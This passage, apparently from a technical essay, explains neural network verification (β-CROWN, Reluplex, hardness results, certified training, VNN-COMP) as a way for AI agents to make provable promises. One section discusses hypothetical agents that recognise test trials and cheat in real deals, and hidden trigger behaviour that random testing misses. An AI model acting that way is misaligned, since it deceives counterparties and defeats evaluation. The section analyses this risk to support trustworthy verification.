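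With a single unstable neuron, the best slope happens to give the exact maximum. In a larger network, every unstable neuron has its own slope. The method also needs bounds l and u for each neuron in the middle of the network, and it computes them the same way, using further slopes. Some slack usually remains after tuning because two straight lines cannot match the bend in a ReLU.

### Splitting into cases

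When the bounds remain too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and separates the inputs that make z positive from those that make it negative. In each half, this neuron's ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation. The verifier bounds both halves, sets aside any half in which the promise provably holds, and splits the others on another neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear on each remaining piece and the bounds are exact, so the verifier ends with either a proof or a counterexample. If the agent had promised d ≤ 0.9, the verifier would find that d has a maximum of 1 at z = 0 in the half with z ≥ 0, and it could return x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 as an input that breaks the promise.

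Splitting helps only if the verifier remembers which half it is in. Where z ≥ 0, d = 1 − z = 1 − x₁ + x₂. Over the whole box of inputs, this expression still reaches 2, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but that point belongs to the other half. Earlier verifiers passed the condition z ≥ 0 to a linear programming solver, which handles it correctly but slowly. β-CROWN instead adds the condition to the bound, with a multiplier β that can be any number from 0 upwards:

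d ≤ 1 − z + βz.

Since z is not negative in this half, adding βz never lowers the right side, so the bound is valid for every β. With β = 1, the bound equals 1. In the other half, where z is negative, d = 1 + z ≤ 1 + z − βz, and β = 1 again gives a bound of 1. The bound is below 1.2 in both halves, which proves the promise.

The verifier tunes β the same way it tunes the slopes. The multipliers also let it detect combinations of splits that no input can satisfy, such as z ≥ 0 together with x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5, because the bound can then improve without limit. CROWN with splitting but without multipliers misses these cases and is not complete. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete.

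Experiments with the verifier β-CROWN suggest that many rough bounds can be more useful than a few precise ones, since a graphics processor can compute bounds for a large batch of cases at once. On one small image classifier, a verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average, and exceeded the one-hour limit on 36% of the properties. With the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per property, took 226 seconds on average, and exceeded the limit on 6%. A better rule, which tries out a few candidate neurons before choosing one, cut β-CROWN's average time to 118 seconds.

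Splitting can also determine whether a verifier is useful. For one digit classifier, CROWN alone proved for only 1% of 200 test images that small changes could not alter the label. β-CROWN, which adds splitting, proved this for 70.5%. No verifier could have proved it for more than 76.5%, because the network mislabelled the other images or an attack had found a small change that altered the label.

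A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs instead of the neurons, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes. The bounds become tighter as the pieces shrink. In the example, even interval bounds prove the promise when a 10-by-10 grid divides the box into 100 squares, but a 9-by-9 grid is too coarse. Splitting on the sign of z needed only two pieces. With ten inputs, a grid of the same fineness would have ten billion cells. Verifiers save work by splitting only where they need to, but input splitting is still suited to networks with few inputs.

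A bound that fails to prove the promise can still narrow down where a violation could occur. With slope 0, the bound was d ≤ 1 + z, so any violation requires z > 0.2. But the ReLU is active for such z, so d = 1 − z, which is below 0.8. No violation is possible, and the verifier can stop without splitting. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning throughout the network. On one benchmark it eliminated up to 96% of the cases.

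### Verifiers built on solvers

Some verifiers build on general-purpose solvers for logic and linear equations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex gives every variable a tentative value and then repairs the values that fall outside their limits. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to be wrong for that input. In the example, it would search for values with d > 1.2, starting from an assignment in which ReLU(z) might be wrong and repairing errors one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only when repairs do not settle it. If the search rules out every possibility, the promise holds.

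The researchers tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for instance, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Many of the ReLUs never needed splitting.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* also summarises two later tools. Marabou 2.0 adds up the amounts by which a tentative solution violates the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. NeuralSAT records each combination of active and inactive neurons it finds to be impossible, so it can skip every later case containing that combination. These tools overlap with the bound-based ones, since all of them bound neurons and split cases.

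### Why the worst case is hard

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. For a ReLU network, the question "Does some input break this promise?" is in NP, because an input that breaks the promise is the evidence. The question is also NP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

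*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that the opposite question, whether the promise holds on every input, is coNP-complete. A single input is enough to show a counterparty that a promise is false, but nobody knows a form of short evidence that exists for every true promise.

The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. An example of the puzzle is

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

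The task is to make each letter true or false so that every bracket, or clause, contains at least one true term. In the network, each letter becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. For a clause with terms r, s and t, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − r − s − t).

This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds these values to get the number of satisfied clauses. If there are k clauses, the property "the sum is always below k" is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

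So far this works only if every input is 0 or 1. Setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy any clause, since the three terms would add up to 1.5. To close this loophole, the network has an extra output for each input x:

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5.

This output is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The verifier must then decide whether any input makes the sum equal k and all the extra outputs zero. A verifier that always decided this quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

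Katz and colleagues published the original version of this argument. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) and a single output. The hard part is working out which ReLUs are active. Once a verifier has fixed whether each one is active, what remains is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Verification is therefore tractable when the number of ReLUs is below a fixed limit.

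Verification is also easier when a network has few inputs and few layers. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, on each of which it is linear, and a verifier could check every region. With n neurons in each of h hidden layers and d inputs, the number of regions can grow roughly as n to the power h × d. At 100 neurons per layer, that is about 10,000 regions for one hidden layer and two inputs, and about 10³⁰ for three hidden layers and five inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can do fundamentally better than this enumeration on all networks.

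Recurrent networks, which read sequences of any length and carry a memory from one step to the next, are harder still to verify. Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some sequence makes its output reach a given threshold. An agent that remembers a long negotiation could run into this problem. A promise limited to a fixed number of steps avoids it, because the network can then be unrolled into an ordinary network without recurrence.

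### What hardness means in practice

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular trained network isn't necessarily hard to verify. Katz and colleagues found that performance in practice can be quite reasonable.

The 3-SAT construction uses weights that line up exactly, but adding a little random noise to the weights does not guarantee that verification becomes easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that no sound and complete verifier is fast for every starting network, even when its running time is averaged over the noise, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The noise in the proof has a standard deviation of about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1. A little random noise does make the simplex algorithm's worst cases easy, which helps to explain why that algorithm is fast in practice.

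The proof uses puzzles in which either some assignment satisfies all the clauses or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. The difference in the network's output between these two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, so it stays larger than the combined effect of the noise. But these networks were built to be hard, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are like them.

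A dishonest agent could deliberately build a network that is hard to verify, but it would gain little, because a counterparty will decline the deal without a proof. An honest agent therefore has an incentive to choose a network that is easy to verify.

### Training for verifiability

The agent in the example could make its promise easier to prove by multiplying every demand by 0.6. The interval bound on d would then fall from 2 to 1.2, and the crudest method would prove the promise. However, the agent would demand 40% less than before, even though its original network never broke the promise.

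Certified training looks for a cheaper way to make a network provable. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the outputs for a range of inputs around each example, and from these a verified loss, which is the loss for the worst outputs that the bounds allow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe a basic version from 2019 that minimises

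κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (verified loss).

At the start, κ is 1 and the range of inputs is narrow. During an early phase of training, κ falls to 0 while the range widens to its full size.

The verified loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. It can be large because the network behaves badly somewhere in the range or because the bounds are loose. Training reduces both problems, so a verifier can easily confirm the resulting network's behavior. Newer methods mix the verified loss with the loss on the worst inputs a search can find, which underestimates the true worst case.

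All the leading training methods compute their bounds with intervals. These bounds are loose, but surprisingly, networks trained with them have so far given the best results. SABR, one of these methods, computes bounds for only part of the range, so its training loss guarantees nothing. A separate verifier checks the finished network with more precise methods, so the final proof is no weaker, and a counterparty doesn't have to trust the training or know how it worked.

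Such networks usually perform far worse on ordinary inputs than conventionally trained ones. Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up, and Kaulen and colleagues compared the methods across the whole range of tradeoffs instead of at a single setting. With careful tuning, most methods improved on their published results for both ordinary accuracy and provable guarantees. The comparison also showed that the field had recently progressed less than it had seemed, especially when the network had to withstand larger changes to its inputs. SABR generally did best when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and a method called MTL-IBP generally did best when provable guarantees were the priority.

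Certified training also doesn't guarantee that a verifier will finish a proof in time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included a "Challenging Certified Training" benchmark, and many of its instances remained undecided.

In the trust game, a proof that wins the counterparty's trust raises the committing agent's payoff from 1 to 3. Training for verifiability is worthwhile if the loss of accuracy lowers the agent's payoff by less than 2. That loss may be greater for promises than for image classifiers, because a promise often covers a much wider range of inputs than the small neighbourhood around an image, and wider ranges make interval bounds looser. If the same network also makes the agent's other decisions, those may get worse too. The agent could limit the damage by giving the promised decision to a small separate network with few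 inputs, which would also be easier to verify.

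## How large a network can be verified, and what sampling adds

How large a network can be verified depends heavily on what the agent promises. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers. The networks in the 2025 round ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and a network's size was a poor guide to how hard it was to verify.

### The competition

Each problem in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers group related problems into benchmarks and run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. In the 2025 round, as Kaulen and colleagues report, a tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Under these rules, a tool gains points on average by guessing if it is right more than 15 times in 16, which is far too low a standard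 for a counterparty with 1,000 at stake.

The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, and every benchmark counts equally. Seven tools competed to the end. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that tunes the slopes α and the multipliers β, won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points on the 16 regular benchmarks. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2, and PyRAT, a tool from the French research agency CEA, came third with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems. The 124 it left unsolved all involved image classifiers with 784 to 9,408 inputs.

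The table gives its results on some of the regular and extended benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the property covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to the pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges of all inputs | 21 of 21 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
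| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 125 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Wide ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state of a controlled system | 12 of 12 |

The people who propose a benchmark also choose its problems, so the number solved is an imperfect measure of difficulty. For the vision transformers, they left out images for which an attack had found a counterexample or a basic method had found a proof. They also made these networks much shallower and narrower than usual because transformers are hard to verify. The networks are about 1/2,000 the size of VGG-16, but the winning tool could not solve three eighths of the problems within the 100 seconds allowed for each.

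VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014. Each of its 18 properties requires that the label of one image stay the same when selected pixels change slightly. Some properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all of them to change. A proof of this kind covers a tiny part of the network's possible inputs.

The safety certificates are closer to what a promise requires. Each of these networks combines a model of a physical system, its controller and a function meant to separate safe states from unsafe ones. The property is that the function never accepts a forbidden state, and that a system starting in an accepted state stays in accepted states. Both conditions must hold everywhere in the state space. Six of the 12 properties were true, and PyRAT proved only two of those six, although it proved 13 of the 17 true properties of VGG-16, which has at least 30,000 times as many parameters.

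According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the next round grew to 13 tools and 3,618 problems, and α,β-CROWN won again. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months using an AI coding tool that mostly ran Claude Opus 4.8. VGG-16 was still the largest network whose size the organisers listed, and the vision transformers were no larger than in the previous round.

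Verification tools have clearly improved on problems of a fixed size. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, checking a property could take anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within about two minutes each.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

A verifier has to consider many cases when many neurons are unstable, meaning active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. The number of unstable neurons depends on both the region and the network.

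Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and each neuron multiplies each of its 1,000 inputs by 0.03 or −0.03 and adds up the results. Suppose also that these sums follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 at the centre of the region. If every input can move by up to ε, a sum can move by up to 1,000 × 0.03 × ε = 30ε, so a neuron is unstable if its sum at the centre is less than 30ε from zero.

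| What may change | How far a sum can move | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One input, by up to 0.5 | 0.015 | about 12 |
| All inputs, by up to 1/255 | 0.12 | about 94 |
| All inputs, by up to 0.5 | 15 | all 1,000 |

The layer has a million weights in every row of the table, but 12 unstable neurons allow at most 4,096 on/off combinations, while 94 allow up to about 2 × 10²⁸. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the last row covers every possible input, as a promise with no restriction on inputs would.

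Depth makes this worse because loose bounds on one layer make more neurons in the next layer look unstable, which loosens the bounds further. Splitting the input ranges avoids much of this difficulty when there are few inputs, which helps explain how three tools solved all 21 problems for image generators with up to 68 million parameters and five inputs.

One benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons. It uses a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. In 2025 the benchmark had 220 problems, a mixture of originals from earlier rounds, including some from the collision-avoidance benchmark, and rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of them, and the runner-up, PyRAT, solved 77. A verifier can therefore succeed with one version of a policy and fail with another that behaves identically.

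Adding parameters can still make a network harder to verify, even when it was trained for verifiability. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports timeout rates for standard and wider versions of the seven-layer image classifiers in the "Challenging Certified Training" benchmark. With 1,000 seconds per property and changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of properties for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one. For networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the rate was about 1.3% for both versions. These networks were easier to verify but far less accurate, at about 57% against 84% or more.

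### Faster search, more memory and tighter bounds

Clip-and-Verify, one of several recent methods that extend what verifiers can do, uses bounds from failed proof attempts to rule out parts of the input region. The amount of computation required was an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues calculate that tightening every internal bound of a vision transformer with 76,000 parameters would require solving about 152,000 optimisation problems for each case. They reduce each problem to a search for the best value of a single multiplier, which is about 880 times faster than using a standard solver. With this method, α,β-CROWN finished proofs about the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone that had previously exceeded the time limit.

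Verifiers can also choose better splits by using lookahead. A simple form is to try out a few candidate neurons before splitting one. In 2026 researchers gave α,β-CROWN and Marabou a more general version that also reuses facts learned during the trials. Both verifiers became consistently faster and solved up to 57% more problems.

On wide networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports that verifying a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons took about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor. Dividing both the weights and the calculation between two processors halved the memory needed on each, but it makes the bounds looser in deeper networks. A second approach divides only the stored weights and reassembles them one layer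 at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single processor, and it cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. However, once a verifier starts splitting the problem into cases, most of the memory goes to the slopes it tunes for each neuron, so dividing the weights helps less. Adding processors also doesn't reduce the number of cases.

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, have an additional difficulty called attention. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and patches of the picture in an image model. For each token, an attention head computes scores s₁, ..., s_K for the K tokens it looks at, and turns them into weights with the softmax function:

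weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + ... + e^(s_K)).

Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Each softmax weight depends on all the scores, whereas a ReLU depends on a single number.

Suppose an attention head takes a weighted average of the values 0, 1 and 2, with each weight proportional to e^s, and a verifier knows only that each e^s lies between 1 and 2. Any one weight can be as low as 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2. Bounding the weights separately therefore gives a lower bound of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 for the average. This is too low because the weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all be 0.2. The true minimum is 0.75, which occurs when e^s is 2 for the value 0 and 1 for the other two.

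*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the minimum always occurs when the tokens with the smallest values get their highest possible scores and the others get their lowest, so a verifier needs to compare only K + 1 candidates instead of 2^K. For small networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones, with each image cut into 16 patches, this raised the share of images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8% when each pixel value could change by 0.03. For networks that tell all ten digits apart, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%, even with the smaller limit of 0.02.

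The gains also faded as sequences grew longer. In synthetic tests, the method succeeded in 18% of trials with four tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. An agent that reads contracts or negotiates by e-mail would need to handle thousands of tokens. The method already gives the best possible bound from a separate range for each score, so further progress has to come from tracking how the scores vary together.

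### Language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16. It is much harder to verify, mainly because of the set of inputs that a useful promise would cover.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try a number of sequences proportional to this total in the worst case. A verifier that can read the weights might do better, but only if it has a compact description of the set of texts it must check. For a network with one numerical input, "every invoice from 0 to 100 dollars" is such a description, but it is much less clear how to compactly describe every message in which a customer asks for a refund.

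Most verifiers of language models therefore work with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. They prove that small changes to these numbers leave some result unchanged. But very few lists of numbers correspond to actual tokens. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed changes only 3 to 7% as large as the smallest change that would turn one token into another. A region of that size contains no text other than the original, so a proof about it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a differently worded message.

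A VNN-COMP benchmark on sentence classification uses larger regions. One of its two classifiers recognises questions about whether a chatbot is a machine, which matters for a chatbot that promises to answer them truthfully. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a small network with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs classifies it. Each property covers a box that contains the embeddings of many rephrasings of a question. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems in the benchmark, proving 433 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 647. But the proofs cover only the small classifier, so they do not apply to a new rephrasing if the language model places it outside the box.

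Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model with a fixed number of states. Each token it reads moves it between states with certain weights. The weight of a whole text is the product of the weights along each path through the states, summed over all paths. Because the number of states is finite, existing algorithms can prove things about texts of every length.

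The first step in converting a transformer to an automaton is to show that a recurrent network can compute attention by keeping running totals of the softmax numerator and denominator. The second is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, where each cell holds the network's output for that combination. If a few patterns explain most of the table, a standard matrix technique extracts an automaton with one state per pattern.

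The construction covers a single attention layer, while real language models have dozens. The table must also limit the length of the beginnings it covers, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a limit of two tokens already produces 2.5 billion rows. For models whose internals are secret, Agarwal and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether an automaton's distribution over texts is close to the model's. Two distributions can be close overall and still differ completely on rare texts, which could include a breach.

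### Proofs based on how a network works

General-purpose verifiers treat all neurons alike, but researchers who understand how a network performs a task may be able to write a much shorter proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues used this approach to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. More recent work has applied related ideas to networks the size of GPT-2.

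*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies the narrow task of choosing between a single and a double quotation mark when closing a quotation. Somani first trained a GPT-2-sized model with parts that are easier to verify, such as a replacement for softmax made of straight-line pieces. Somani then replaced the attention heads needed for the task with short symbolic programs and adjusted only how the programs' results enter the rest of the network. The circuit, meaning the part of the network that does the task, has only three connections.

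A solver checked this circuit on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. On every prompt, the circuit chose the same mark as a simple reference program, and irrelevant differences between prompts did not affect the choice. Each of the three connections was necessary for the right answer on 640 prompts. The choice also stayed the same under every change of up to 0.01 in each number that the circuit passes to its final step.

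Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would have been enough to show that it agrees with the reference program. The solver is useful mainly for the last result, which covers infinitely many internal states. Somani states that the circuit belongs to a model he constructed, and that he did not verify the original model. The solver found a prompt outside the chosen set on which the circuit fails. For the similar task of closing square and curly brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

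In his smaller experiments, Somani installed a symbolic program in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and continued training. The network performed the task correctly but learned to bypass the program, so a proof about the program would not have established anything about the network's behavior. To prevent this in the larger model, he allowed training to change only parameters that have no effect when the program is switched off.

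Zhang and colleagues certified which word an attention head in an unmodified GPT-2 attends to most. Earlier researchers had found two heads in the first layer that detect repeated names, and both appear to do this on ordinary sentences. For changes of up to 0.0005 in the embeddings, the method proved that one head kept its target on all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head on only one sentence. At 0.002, it could certify neither head.

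These first-layer results are proofs, but for deeper layers and the model's final output, the method estimates part of its approximation error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. An extensive search found no counterexample, though the estimate could still be too low. Proving which tokens an attention head attends to is also far from proving that an agent will pay. So far, none of these methods comes close to proving that a full-sized language model will keep a commercially useful promise.

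### What repeated trials can show

A counterparty can instead test the agent in many situations that the promise covers and count how often the agent breaks it. This works for a network of any size, even if its weights are secret.

If the agent breaks its promise with probability p, independently in each trial, the chance of seeing no breach in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so after n trials without a breach, the counterparty can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 3/n. In the trust game, dealing is worthwhile if p is less than 2/(3 + L), so the counterparty needs about 1.5 × (3 + L) trials without a breach. For a loss of L = 1,000, that is about 1,500 trials, or about 2,400 if one of them is a breach. For a loss of a million, it is 1.5 million trials without a breach.

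A counterparty with a more favourable opinion of the agent could accept fewer trials. If it initially considers every breach rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after n clean trials it should estimate the chance of a breach in the next trial as 1/(n + 2). On that basis, 500 trials are enough for L = 1,000. A counterparty that already suspects fraud needs more evidence, and possibly evidence of a different kind.

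The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the actual deal. In the payment example, the agent withheld payment for invoices between 73.25 and 73.75 dollars. A tester who picks 1,500 amounts at random, to the cent, has less than one chance in 1,000 of missing this gap. If the agent refuses to pay only at exactly 73.50, the same tester has an 86% chance of missing it. This hardly matters when invoices are random, because the agent then cheats in about one in 10,000 deals. But if the agent can choose what to order, it can order goods for exactly 73.50 and cheat every time. A proof covers every amount from 0 to 100 dollars, so it holds no matter who picks the amount.

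Sampling can give many wrong verdicts even for small networks. SobolBox, a tool in VNN-COMP 2025, looks for counterexamples among sampled inputs and then searches around the most promising ones. If it finds none, it reports the property as true, a verdict its author calls high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence classifiers, it reported 795 properties as true. Kaulen and colleagues record that α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of these and found counterexamples to the other 362.

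### Agents that behave differently when tested

The number of trials stops mattering if the agent can recognise them. Suppose an agent cheats whenever it believes a deal is real, and mistakes only one trial in 10,000 for a real deal. It has an 86% chance of getting through 1,500 trials without a breach, and may then cheat in nearly every real deal. The counterparty has correctly estimated the breach rate in trials, but cannot infer the breach rate in real deals from it.

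An agent may easily recognise a trial if the sums are too small, the goods don't exist, or 1,500 similar requests arrive in an hour. Even if it can't, its owner can wait until the trials are over and then change the agent's instructions. People can also give a network hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and random trials are unlikely to reveal it.

A published cheating rate has the same limits. Suppose a testing company puts two agents through 25 scenarios and finds that one cheats in 0.8% of runs and the other in 4%. If these were the agents' breach rates in the trust game, a counterparty could deal with the first if L was below 247 and with the second if L was below 47.

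Such rates could help a counterparty choose between the two agents. But cheating on a task is not the same as breaking a promise to another agent, and an average can hide large differences between scenarios. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a rate of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The average would then understate the risk to a counterparty whose deal resembles that one scenario. The rate also applies only to the model and instructions that the company tested.

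The counterparty could try to make its trials indistinguishable from real deals, for example by mixing them with genuine orders. This is cheap for small purchases, and an agent that cannot tell trials from real deals has to behave well in both. It is much harder when L is 1,000. If the agent can see how much is at stake, a convincing trial must put the full amount at risk, and a dishonest agent can take it in the first trial.

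## Which promises can be written as provable properties

An agent cannot evade a proof by telling trials from real deals. But somebody must first write the promise as a formula about the network's numerical inputs and outputs, and some promises fit this form much better than others.

### Properties of a single decision

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define a network f as locally robust around an input x̂ if

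‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is the distance between two lists of numbers and ε and δ are small. For an agent that values goods from photographs, this could mean that slight changes to the pixels never move its valuation by more than a dollar. As a promise, this is worth little. It guarantees a stable valuation but not a correct one, and an agent that values everything at zero is perfectly robust.

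Bounds on outputs are more useful. They have the form

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in X,

and both the payment promise and the cap on demands from a shared stock are of this kind. So are most of the properties that engineers wrote for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One of them requires that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The engineers could write this down because the five inputs are physical quantities, such as distance, angle and speed.

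A network is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input, with the others unchanged, never lowers the output:

if x₁ ≤ x₁′, then f(x₁, x₂) ≤ f(x₁′, x₂).

A seller might promise monotonicity, meaning that it will never deliver less to a buyer who pays more. The network from the shared-stock example is not monotone. When the other agent claims 0.5, the network outputs a demand for 1 unit if the stock is 0.5 but only 0.5 units if the stock is 1.

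Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, but the usual verifier analyzes only one. A common solution is to join two copies of the network into a larger one that takes both inputs and returns the difference between their outputs, which doubles the number of neurons. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the format in which most verifiers read properties, can refer to only one network at a time, so such comparisons need special tools. The format also requires the user to describe a breach instead of the promise, and a user who negates the promise incorrectly will get a valid proof of something other than the promise.

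Bollig defines a logic that covers all these properties. Its formulas combine linear inequalities with "and", "not", "for every" and "there is", and can involve several networks. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide whether a given formula is true. If the networks may also use certain smooth functions, the question of whether such an algorithm exists is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which was still open in April 2026.

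### Promises without an end date

Many promises cover a whole series of decisions. Suppose an agent buys on credit and promises never to owe more than 100 dollars. At the start of a round it owes D. It buys goods worth p, at most 10 dollars, and its network chooses a repayment f(D, p). The agent will keep its promise forever if it starts without debt and

0 ≤ D + p − f(D, p) ≤ 100 for every D from 0 to 100 and every p from 0 to 10.

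This is a bound on a single decision, so an ordinary verifier can check it. For example, if the network always repays a tenth of the debt D, the new debt is 0.9D + p. Since D is at most 100 and p is at most 10, the new debt is at most 90 + 10 = 100.

The debts from 0 to 100 form an invariant, a set of states that contains every possible starting state and that no step leads out of. A barrier certificate describes such a set by a function B that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every forbidden one. It must also satisfy

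if B(state) ≤ 0, then B(next state) ≤ 0.

The function B(D) = D − 100 works here. A Lyapunov function V instead proves that a system settles at a target. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. If the agent stops buying, V(D) = D shrinks by a tenth each round, so a debt of 100 dollars falls below one dollar after 44 rounds.

The hard part is finding the right set or function. A ceiling of 50 dollars would not work for this agent, because a debt of 50 dollars can grow to 55 in one round. If the agent starts with no debt and buys as much as it can, its debt will first exceed 50 dollars in the seventh round, so a promise to stay within 50 dollars for six rounds would be true.

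### A network in a loop with its environment

In the credit example, simple arithmetic determines the next state. When a network steers a vehicle, the next state depends on equations of motion, and small errors in the bounds can grow with every decision. A reachability property states that from every starting state in a set X₀, the system avoids a forbidden set U up to time T:

for every x(0) in X₀ and every t from 0 to T, x(t) is not in U.

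Other versions require the system to reach a target set. The tools compute a region guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in, and move it forward through the network and the equations in turn.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition for neural network verification tools. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, were run on 12 benchmarks whose states consist of two to 12 numbers. Each network had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

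| System | Numbers in the state | Property | Tools with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | All four, within 4 seconds each |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Reach a target height and stay near it, within 5 seconds | CORA in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | None |

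The docking problem has a small state and simple equations, but its speed limit is not linear, and no tool has proved that the controller obeys the limit for the full set of starting states. The way a controller is trained also affects how long verification takes. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller that steers a robot around an obstacle, and about two seconds to verify one trained to withstand uncertainty about the robot's state.

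In one benchmark, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate within the limits of the advice. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that it avoids a near collision if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but both find a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one. A promise about an outcome that two agents produce together likewise depends on what the proof assumes about the other agent.

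### Several agents, and agents that remember

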